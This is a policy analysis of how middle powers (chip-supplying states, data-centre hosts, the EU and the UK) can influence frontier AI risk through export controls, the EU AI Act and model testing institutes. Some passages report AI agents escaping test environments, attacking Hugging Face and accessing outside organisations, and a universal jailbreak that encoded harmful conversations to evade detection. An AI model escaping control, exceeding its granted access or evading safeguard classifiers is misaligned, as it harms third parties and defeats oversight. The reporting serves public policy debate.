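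Under the strict policy, the American advantage in 2030 could be 17 times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, or only 5 times if it grows quickly. Huang's side is right that China's own production will eventually matter most. But Epoch's forecast for Huawei makes rapid growth before 2028 look unlikely, and the Chinese government already wants to replace American chips regardless of US policy. In 2025 it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the United States had allowed them again. The controls probably give American developers more time, but they reduce catastrophic risk only if the developers use some of that time for safety instead of simply extending their lead.

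### Smuggling

Smugglers have weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with chips reported missing outside China in court documents and by journalists. These add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

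Investigators don't find every smuggler, so Epoch scaled up the known cases. If investigators found a quarter of all smuggled chips, the true total would be about 1.2 million, before deductions for false allegations and chips that never reached China. With those deductions, and a detection rate anywhere between 10 and 80 percent, this method gives about 530,000 chips. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, and gives about 700,000.

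The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend partly on the same newspaper investigations. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, which implies that China has about 9 percent of the total. Epoch's later work with customs records offers another check, putting China's share at about 10 percent. A much larger smuggling estimate would be harder to reconcile with that figure.

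Chips are easy to smuggle because they are small and valuable. An EUV machine is as large as a bus and needs regular maintenance from ASML's engineers, so controls on these machines are much easier to enforce. Some American policymakers want a way to check where individual chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses how such checks could reveal smuggling. The checks might also help countries verify an agreement to limit training, since inspectors would first need to know where the chips are.

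### Whether the chip-making states could act alone

Restricting sales to China is the easiest way for the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea to use its position, because the US government already wants such restrictions. It would be far harder to pressure American developers, for instance by refusing to supply chips or machines until they accepted outside safety tests.

The threat of a halt in chip production would be serious, because Nvidia alone will add more AI compute this year than the whole world had in January. If TSMC stopped production for a year, developers' compute would stop growing, but they could still train models on their existing chips and improve their algorithms. A stoppage would therefore slow a dangerous project but not necessarily end it.

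**Taiwan** could cause the most immediate disruption but has the least freedom to do so. It needs American weapons, and probably American forces, to resist a Chinese invasion, so it seems very unlikely to risk restricting chip exports to the United States. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Taiwan has tried using chips as leverage at least once. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days.

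Taiwan also matters because other countries might fight over it. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year (Insurance Journal, 2026). Preventing such a war would reduce the danger of conflict between two countries with frontier AI, but that depends more on diplomacy and defence than on Taiwan's power over AI developers.

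**The Netherlands** has more freedom, but its controls take effect slowly. After American pressure, it has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it extended its controls to some older types of machine. Withholding new machines from TSMC would limit the company's expansion over several years but wouldn't stop the machines it already owns. The United States could retaliate by blocking the American parts that ASML needs.

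The Netherlands can face damaging retaliation when it acts against a large power. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of parts, and the government suspended its order in November. A dispute over frontier AI would probably bring a stronger response than this one over cheap components.

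**Japan** put pressure on South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, by tightening controls on exports of three materials used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other suppliers and developed their own materials, and Japan dropped the restrictions in 2023. The episode shows that an American ally can use a chokepoint without Washington's direction, but that doing so encourages customers to end their dependence on it. Putting pressure on American companies would hurt Japan much more, because it depends on the United States for its defence.

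**South Korea** matters most for limiting Chinese chip production, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If smugglers stopped bringing Korean HBM into China, Huawei would have to make fewer chips. South Korea has less leverage over American developers, who can buy some HBM from Micron. SK Hynix also has factories in China that need American equipment, and Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* reports that SK Hynix was negotiating licences for that equipment in October 2026. The South Korean government has to consider the American forces on its territory, its companies' need for American permission to equip their factories in China, and the possibility that the Chinese government could punish those factories.

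China shows what a more independent country can do. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths. It suspended them after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its sanctions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's threat was credible because it does not rely on the United States for protection and was willing to accept losses.

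A safer way for the allied states to use their position is to refuse to tighten controls on China. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if they lost the whole Chinese market at once. Companies from South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion of that. Long's think tank opposes broad controls, and the model assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop those companies from replacing American suppliers. Even so, the estimate shows why Washington cannot assume its allies will cooperate, and why it wants legal power over their exports.

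None of the four is likely to use its chokepoint alone to make American developers safer, though acting together would reduce the risk of being singled out. They have much more influence over China's compute. Part of that influence is American, because Washington can punish them for selling too much, but it finds it harder to make them enforce their rules well. A Dutch official who decides whether ASML may repair a machine in China, or a Korean official who investigates missing memory chips, may therefore affect the capability gap more than a minister who signs a declaration on AI safety.

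### Malaysia and the Gulf states as hosts

Malaysia is a popular place to build data centres and apparently a route for smuggling chips to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Exporters may have hidden the shipments from Malaysian officials, while importers had less reason to hide them because selling controlled chips is legal inside China. Differences in how countries classify goods could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

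In 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, which would avoid the need to smuggle chips. Fortune (2025) reports that the Malaysian government was checking the story. Moving a trained model across a border is much easier than moving thousands of chips, so controls on where chips are located could not prevent this on their own. The new American rule on remote use is meant to prevent it, but it can work only if data centres know who their customers really are.

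Malaysia can affect whether these controls work, since its officials can inspect data centres and stop shipments. It has used this power mainly in response to the United States. In March 2025 it planned tighter rules after the United States asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune. If Malaysia refused such requests, the United States could stop supplying the chips, as the licence requirement of November 2026 shows.

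American enforcement has its own weaknesses. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, notes that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. The Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. Rhodium mentions reports that officials had delayed the blacklisting for months after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted them. Until then, a Malaysian inspector would have struggled to stop Megaspeed because Washington had not acted against it.

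The Gulf states are stronger partners because they have money and cheap energy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for large data centres, and their investment funds have bought stakes in American AI companies, which gives them access to executives and perhaps some indirect influence. But they need American licences for the chips, and their location is a risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, during the war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI and slow data centre construction, although it would probably not derail the worldwide expansion.

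A host country would become much more important if a frontier developer trained its best model there. The government could then switch off the power, enter the building or seize the computers that hold the model's weights. This direct influence could increase risk if the government wanted to steal the model. For now, a developer that disliked its host's demands could move most work to the United States, where nearly three-quarters of the compute is. Gulf governments would gain bargaining power if electricity shortages or local opposition made it hard to build enough data centres in the United States.

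## Market rules that reach foreign developers

A government that hosts no frontier developer and controls no chokepoint can still set conditions that foreign companies must meet to sell to its residents. The EU has gone further with this than any other middle power. Its AI Act covers every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. OpenAI, for example, must comply with the Act because it sells ChatGPT in the EU.

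The threat of being shut out of a market sways foreign developers only if they would lose a lot by leaving. The EU has about 450 million residents, many of them rich enough to pay for AI, so few developers would readily leave. New Zealand could pass the same law as the EU, but a developer that disliked it could leave without losing much money. A government also needs something to act against when a company stays and disobeys, such as a local office, a bank account or business customers who don't want to break the law themselves.

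European customers extend the EU AI Act's influence a little beyond the companies it covers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) describes African companies that may fall outside the Act but whose European clients still ask for evidence about testing, human oversight and cybersecurity. Those that build their products on a frontier model will probably have to get some of that evidence from the model's developer.

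### What the EU requires

The Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content, and document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks. The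 Act addresses catastrophic risk much more directly than most AI laws.

A duty to "reduce risk" doesn't specify what companies must do, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that does. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Those that don't sign must show it in another way.

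*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reports that Meta refused to sign and said the code set Europe "down the wrong path". None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

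The Act applies to a Chinese company that places a model on the EU market. But if the company publishes the model's weights and owns little in Europe, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine and could not recall copies already downloaded. In practice, the Act constrains American developers more than Chinese ones. A much stricter version could slow the leaders more than their closest followers, which is what American politicians fear from their own regulation.

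### Delays and the first cases

The delays to the EU's AI Act mostly affect parts that matter little for catastrophic risk. In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The dates in the table come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) and 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

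| Rules | Start date | Delayed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | No |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Yes |

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines and order a provider to fix problems. It can also make a provider withdraw a model from the market (高). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

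The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then.

The AI Office's first difficult case concerns AI agents that broke out of tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and in a separate incident Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier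 models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a company puts a system on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers have disputed that it does. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

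Another possible argument, that hacking a real company counts as "testing in real-world conditions", looks weaker. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption excludes such testing, but the Act uses the phrase for trials with human participants and official approval, which is a poor description of an agent that escapes from its test environment.

This dispute matters more for catastrophic risk than the size of any fine. A developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and a loss of control could begin while the company is testing that model or using it for its own research. The Commission's interpretation would let the EU regulate some of what a company that sells in Europe does in its California laboratories, while the lawyers' interpretation would largely limit the EU to regulating the models that Europeans use.

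The AI Office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández counts 40 people working on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

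The office also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In November, Pour Demain and other organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as their compute use and their models' test results.

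A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the office. If a simple majority of the panel issues an alert about a model, the Commission can request information, run an evaluation or demand changes. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

### One model for the world or two

Even perfect compliance in Europe would not make a model safer in Texas unless something spreads. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* lists four ways in which EU law could influence AI elsewhere:

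- **The Brussels effect:** companies or governments outside the EU adopt its rules because of the size of its market.
- **Copying:** lawmakers elsewhere borrow from an EU law for other reasons, such as a lack of time or expertise.
- **Shifting norms:** the EU makes a policy seem normal, or persuades others through diplomacy.
- **Providing a testing ground:** others learn from what worked in the EU and what failed.

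Aird observed that newcomers tend to focus on the Brussels effect and thought all four deserved significant weight.

The usual example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Many companies changed how they collect and store personal data to comply, and then had little reason to run a second, weaker system for people outside the EU. EU rules can also lead other countries to pass similar laws. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how exporters that must meet EU standards may lobby their own government to impose the same standards on their domestic competitors.

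Whether EU rules change what AI developers do elsewhere depends on whether developers can cheaply treat Europe differently. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides of the dispute. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers full risk assessments and documentation and everyone else only the minimum. On this view, keeping two sets of paperwork costs little because the company has already paid to build the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

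To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $3 billion in the EU. It can apply a new EU safety measure worldwide, apply it only there and pay to maintain a separate version, or leave the EU market and lose the $3 billion.

| Measure | Yearly cost worldwide | Yearly cost in Europe only | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New paperwork | $500 million | $100 million + $10 million for separate documents | Europe only |
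| Change to the model | $500 million | $100 million + $1 billion for a separate model | Worldwide |
| Expensive change to the model | $2 billion | $400 million + $1 billion for a separate model | Europe only |
| Extremely expensive change | $15 billion | $3 billion + $1 billion for a separate model | Leave Europe |

The first two rows illustrate Christoph's and Iradukunda's arguments. The other two show that developers may not follow even a rule about the model itself outside the EU. The Brussels effect is strongest for measures that change the model but cost little. A long pause in development would be extremely expensive for a developer that is ahead of its rivals, so it is one of the measures that EU market access is least likely to bring about worldwide.

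Some safety measures carry over to every country where a developer sells its model, while others can be limited to one market. A developer usually keeps the same weights for all its customers, so protecting the weights from theft protects everyone. Once it has tested whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it knows the answer wherever it sells. But it can choose to show a risk report only to European officials, and it can vary the filters that screen users' requests by country.

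A developer can also release a model later in Europe or not at all. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, months after its US launch, because of privacy concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could process images from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. These cases show that companies can make separate release decisions for Europe. Leicht claims that they cannot feasibly develop wholly separate products for the European market, which may be true of training.

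Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, because reducing their risks could eventually require changing the model itself. In that case, the EU would have to specify its requirements early enough to influence training. If a requirement comes after training, the developer is much more likely to add an extra filter for Europeans.

There is little evidence of a Brussels effect on frontier safety. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU's code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But OpenAI had published a framework for managing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and California now requires such frameworks too. The evidence would be stronger if a developer adopted a new safety practice worldwide soon after the EU required it, when no American law required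 it and the company had not already planned it.

### How far other governments have followed

Countries can copy the EU's rules without any pressure from the market. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, much as the EU's AI Act does. A law like this gives developers another large market with similar rules, which makes building a separate version for Europe slightly less attractive, but it gives Brazil no power that the EU lacks.

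The August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues is a good test of how far copying has gone. It covers 19 countries and the EU, which the team selected partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and proposed legislation for provisions in four areas:

- assessment of large-scale risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
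- prohibitions, and monitoring for violations
- reporting of serious incidents

They read the primary texts rather than summaries, and checked their findings for each jurisdiction with an outside expert. When they completed a search and found no rule, they recorded a confirmed absence, so readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody checked.

Governments addressed similar topics but required little. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, but only five of those had more than one in each. Only 22 percent of the provisions were binding, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

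Even the binding laws rarely follow the EU's approach to general-purpose AI. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define it. A government that closely copied the EU's rules for developers would almost certainly have copied the definition, because it determines which companies the rules cover. Prohibitions also target uses of AI nearly four times as often as the capabilities of AI systems. A ban on using AI for fraud, for example, lets the police act after someone commits fraud but gives officials no reason to inspect a dangerous model before its release.

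The 22 percent figure counts a major statute and a minor clause equally, so it measures legal force only roughly. The survey also excludes defence and national security, where governments publish little. The survey could soon be out of date, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. Still, if the EU's rules for frontier models had spread widely in the two years after the Act, the survey should have found more binding duties on developers.

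Copying the EU's rules would matter most in the places that host developers. California passed SB 53 a year after the EU adopted its AI Act, and both laws require developers to manage severe risks. But a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, found no direct EU counterpart to two of SB 53's main concepts, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Europe's example may have encouraged California's lawmakers, but they do not seem to have copied much of the Act's text.

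China, which has frontier developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, may also copy other countries. Aird reports second-hand that it often copies Singapore. If it did so in AI law, a few officials in a small, accessible city-state could influence those developers.

China's binding rules for generative AI date from 2023, so China could not have copied them from Singapore's voluntary framework, which came out in 2024. The two approaches are also quite different. The idea that Singapore could influence Chinese policy has some basis, since Deng Xiaoping praised Singapore's social order in 1992, many Chinese officials have studied there, and the two governments jointly developed an industrial park in Suzhou. That is too weak a basis for sending someone to Singapore to influence Beijing on AI, but there may be other reasons to work there.

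### Norms and lessons

The EU could also make safety checks seem like something any responsible government would require. A possible example is the safety plan that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump in September 2026, which includes independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. External evaluation is also one of the subjects the AI Office asks developers about, so an administration that opposes European regulation has accepted one of its main ideas, at least as a voluntary commitment.

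The EU probably doesn't deserve much of the credit. AI agents had been breaking into real companies all summer, and Illinois had already passed a law requiring audits. Meta's behaviour also suggests that the EU's influence is limited. It rejected the EU's code but later signed the White House's plan, perhaps because it preferred a commitment that carried no fines.

Direct diplomacy has not done much better. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the EU failed to persuade Trump to support a global AI agreement and renewed its efforts after the November elections weakened him. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, expects discussions with the new Congress to take time. An American official or company changing position and citing Europe's example as a reason would be good evidence of shifting norms, especially if no recent accident could explain the change.

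A law may prove more useful as a testing ground for other countries, because their lawmakers can learn from it even if it fails. The EU's dispute over escaped agents already shows that a law that applies when a company puts a model on the market may not cover what happens before then. Lawmakers who want to prevent a loss of control should explicitly name internal testing and internal use. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but there is no sign that its sponsors got this idea from Europe.

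According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues compared the EU's AI Act with SB 53 and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. A developer might therefore see a series of failed escape attempts by an AI model without having to tell anyone.

Enforcement began only four months ago, so there is little to learn from yet. Before lawmakers in Sacramento or Washington can use the lessons, someone has to record how developers responded to each request, what the AI Office could not find out and which parts of the law caused trouble, then explain this to them. This work costs little and doesn't require the EU to win any confrontation with an American company.

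### Leicht's objection and the replies to it

Leicht includes the EU among the middle powers that cannot steer American AI development, although he considers the code's safety chapter a very effective way to implement the Act. He doubts whether the Commission could enforce the chapter once it became a real burden, because a developer could ask the US administration for help and use its own economic weight against the EU.

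He also thinks the method becomes less effective with repeated use. The GDPR succeeded partly because officials worked out the details before most politicians paid attention, and companies had adapted by the time opposition grew. AI is now a major political issue and US officials watch closely for foreign rules on American companies, so resistance starts earlier. He expects even a Democratic administration to have little enthusiasm for European regulation of American AI.

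Safety advocates have openly described the Brussels effect as a way to constrain the United States. He also believes this has caused a backlash, making American politicians more hostile to international agreements of any kind. It also hurts advocates' credibility at home, since they are asking their government to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause.

In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules affect American technology companies. That December, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country over the EU's rules for online platforms. A Commission official who is considering a large fine for OpenAI will take the risk of similar retaliation into account, even though neither action was about the AI Act's safety duties.

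Schwab and colleagues' survey of middle powers also supports Leicht. They discuss his critique and write that the published record was not yet enough to answer it. They found that governments outside the EU mostly build ways to observe frontier models and place few duties on the companies that build them, so most middle powers are not trying to do what Leicht says they cannot do.

The EU has arguably done more than Leicht expected. It began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule and has demanded answers from two of the most important American developers. But his prediction concerns enforcement that hurts developers, and answering questions is a small burden. A fine of several hundred million euros, or an order to change a model, would test the prediction properly.

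Leicht doubts that the Act's transparency rules gained much over SB 53, considering the work that went into them. But the Act also lets the AI Office test models itself, demand changes and impose far larger fines than SB 53 allows. More importantly, Congress cannot repeal an EU law. If it replaced the state laws with something weak, the EU's rules could become the strictest binding safety duties that American developers face. This is a good reason to maintain the EU's rules even if they add little today.

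The evidence for a damaging backlash is weaker. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI after the EU adopted its Act, and groups that favour AI safety did well in the November 2026 elections. The association with Europe has clearly not prevented regulation in the United States, though it may still have turned some votes against it or led lawmakers to weaken a bill.

Leicht's two claims are also in tension. If the EU barely affects American developers, they have less reason to complain about it, and if they complain because compliance is expensive, the rules must be having some effect. Both claims could still be true, because politicians can resent a foreign law that changes nothing. That would be the worst outcome for safety advocates, who would face a political backlash without getting safer models.

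His argument is strongest against loud campaigns to control American AI from Brussels, and much weaker against quiet technical work, which he says is how European regulation succeeded in the past. An engineer who joins the AI Office's small evaluation unit and finds a flaw in a model's safeguards gives the developer a reason to fix it for all its users, and is unlikely to provoke anyone in Washington.

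## Model testing and diplomacy in the United Kingdom and elsewhere

People who list the countries that matter most for AI risk often put the United Kingdom third, after the United States and China. Compute doesn't explain this ranking, since those two countries have about 82 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 and all other countries share the rest.

The case for Britain is that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, a British government institute tests frontier models before release, and British governments have persuaded others to discuss the risks from AI. The country also has many specialists outside government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and Apollo Research, which evaluates models. These strengths help Britain learn about risks and persuade others to act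 on them, but they give the government little power to compel developers to act.

### Legal power over Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's managers then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group, Google Brain, so the combined unit has staff in California as well as London.

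British law applies to the London office and the people who work there, but Parliament wrote the relevant laws for other purposes:

- **Investment screening.** Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block deals involving AI companies or their technology. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a Chinese company. They could probably stop Alphabet from selling DeepMind to a hostile buyer, but training or releasing a model isn't a deal.
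- **Export controls.** Ministers can require a licence to send listed technology abroad, including electronically. They could try adding model weights to the list, but this would achieve little if Google kept the weights in American data centres.
- **Competition law.** In October 2025 the competition regulator gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for how Google treats users and rivals. It left out the Gemini assistant, and its aim is fair competition.

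None of these laws clearly lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a parliamentary report from September, reached a similar conclusion about AI law more broadly, finding that it does not target the companies that create AI systems.

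Parliament could change this. A British government with a majority can pass a law much more easily than an American president can. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but it has not passed them. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would say only that the government was keeping all possible interventions under consideration (Narayan (2026)).

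Even if a strict law stopped DeepMind's London researchers from working on a dangerous project, Google could continue it in California, though it would lose time and probably some of its best people. The US government might also object, as it did when Britain reportedly ordered Apple in 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the feature from British users, and that August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

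### What the AI Security Institute can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main reason to rank Britain above other countries without a frontier developer of their own. Its initial budget was £100 million over two years, which Chatham House calculates is less than major developers spend in a week. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

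This is small for a developer but large for a government. The EU's AI Office has far fewer evaluators. The institute pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has recruited top technical people.

Some of the AI Security Institute's findings describe how the technology is changing. For example, it found that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Governments can use such findings to decide how quickly to repair their own systems.

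Other findings have changed what developers do. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described how, starting in May 2025, the institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed some by changing its software and others by adjusting its classifiers.

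Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers found a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests. It encoded harmful conversations so that standard detection missed them. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than just blocking that method.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and each company benefits from appearing cooperative. But the accounts are specific and describe weaknesses that a company would rather not have had, so they are good evidence that the institute makes misuse harder. There is no comparable public case of a developer cancelling a model, or delaying one for months, because of what the institute found. The institute has documented influence over the safeguards around a model, but much less over whether a company builds or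 releases it.

The institute also influences the British government, one of the few whose advisers have tested the models themselves. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this was highly uncertain, and that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said that his warning came partly from the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

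### Seventeen days without access

Developers share their models with the institute voluntarily. It has no legal right to see a model, and it is not a regulator.

This arrangement is fragile. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the White House did this "because they’re American companies", and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

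Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered these models too.

The administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request to the return of access. On 12 October the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). By then the public had been using Opus 5.5 for almost three weeks, so if the institute was only just starting to test it, any problems the institute found would come too late for the developer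 to fix before release.

If developers withdrew access permanently, the institute could still test open-weight models and any closed model on public sale, but it could no longer look for flaws before a model's public release. It would also lose access to versions without safeguards, which testers need to measure a model's full abilities, and to models that companies use only internally. Those internal models matter most for the risk of losing control of AI. The staff's skills would become outdated as models improved.

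The Commons committee wants Parliament to give the government a legal right to access models. This would help if a company stopped cooperating, because it would have to share its model or break British law. It would help much less against a formal order from the US government, like the export directive of June 2026, because an American company facing two conflicting laws would almost certainly obey Washington. But the September message was only a request, and a legal duty in Britain might have given the companies a reason to decline it.

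### Institutes in other countries

Several governments copied the British institute, often with British help. The table ranks seven of them by their power to act on what they find.

| Institute | Its own power over developers | Related powers of its government |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines | The office is part of the European Commission, which holds these powers |
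| US CAISI | None | The Commerce Department can require export licences |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | None | The science ministry can order corrections and fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| UK AISI | None | No general power to halt a release |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | None | Officials can investigate and give guidance but not impose fines under the AI law |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | None | The main AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |
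| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | None | Mostly voluntary frameworks for frontier AI |

An institute without powers of its own can still matter if it is close to officials who have them. CAISI belongs to the same department that shut down Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. In 2025, CAISI also found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

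South Korea is the most interesting of the smaller cases. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. But the maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

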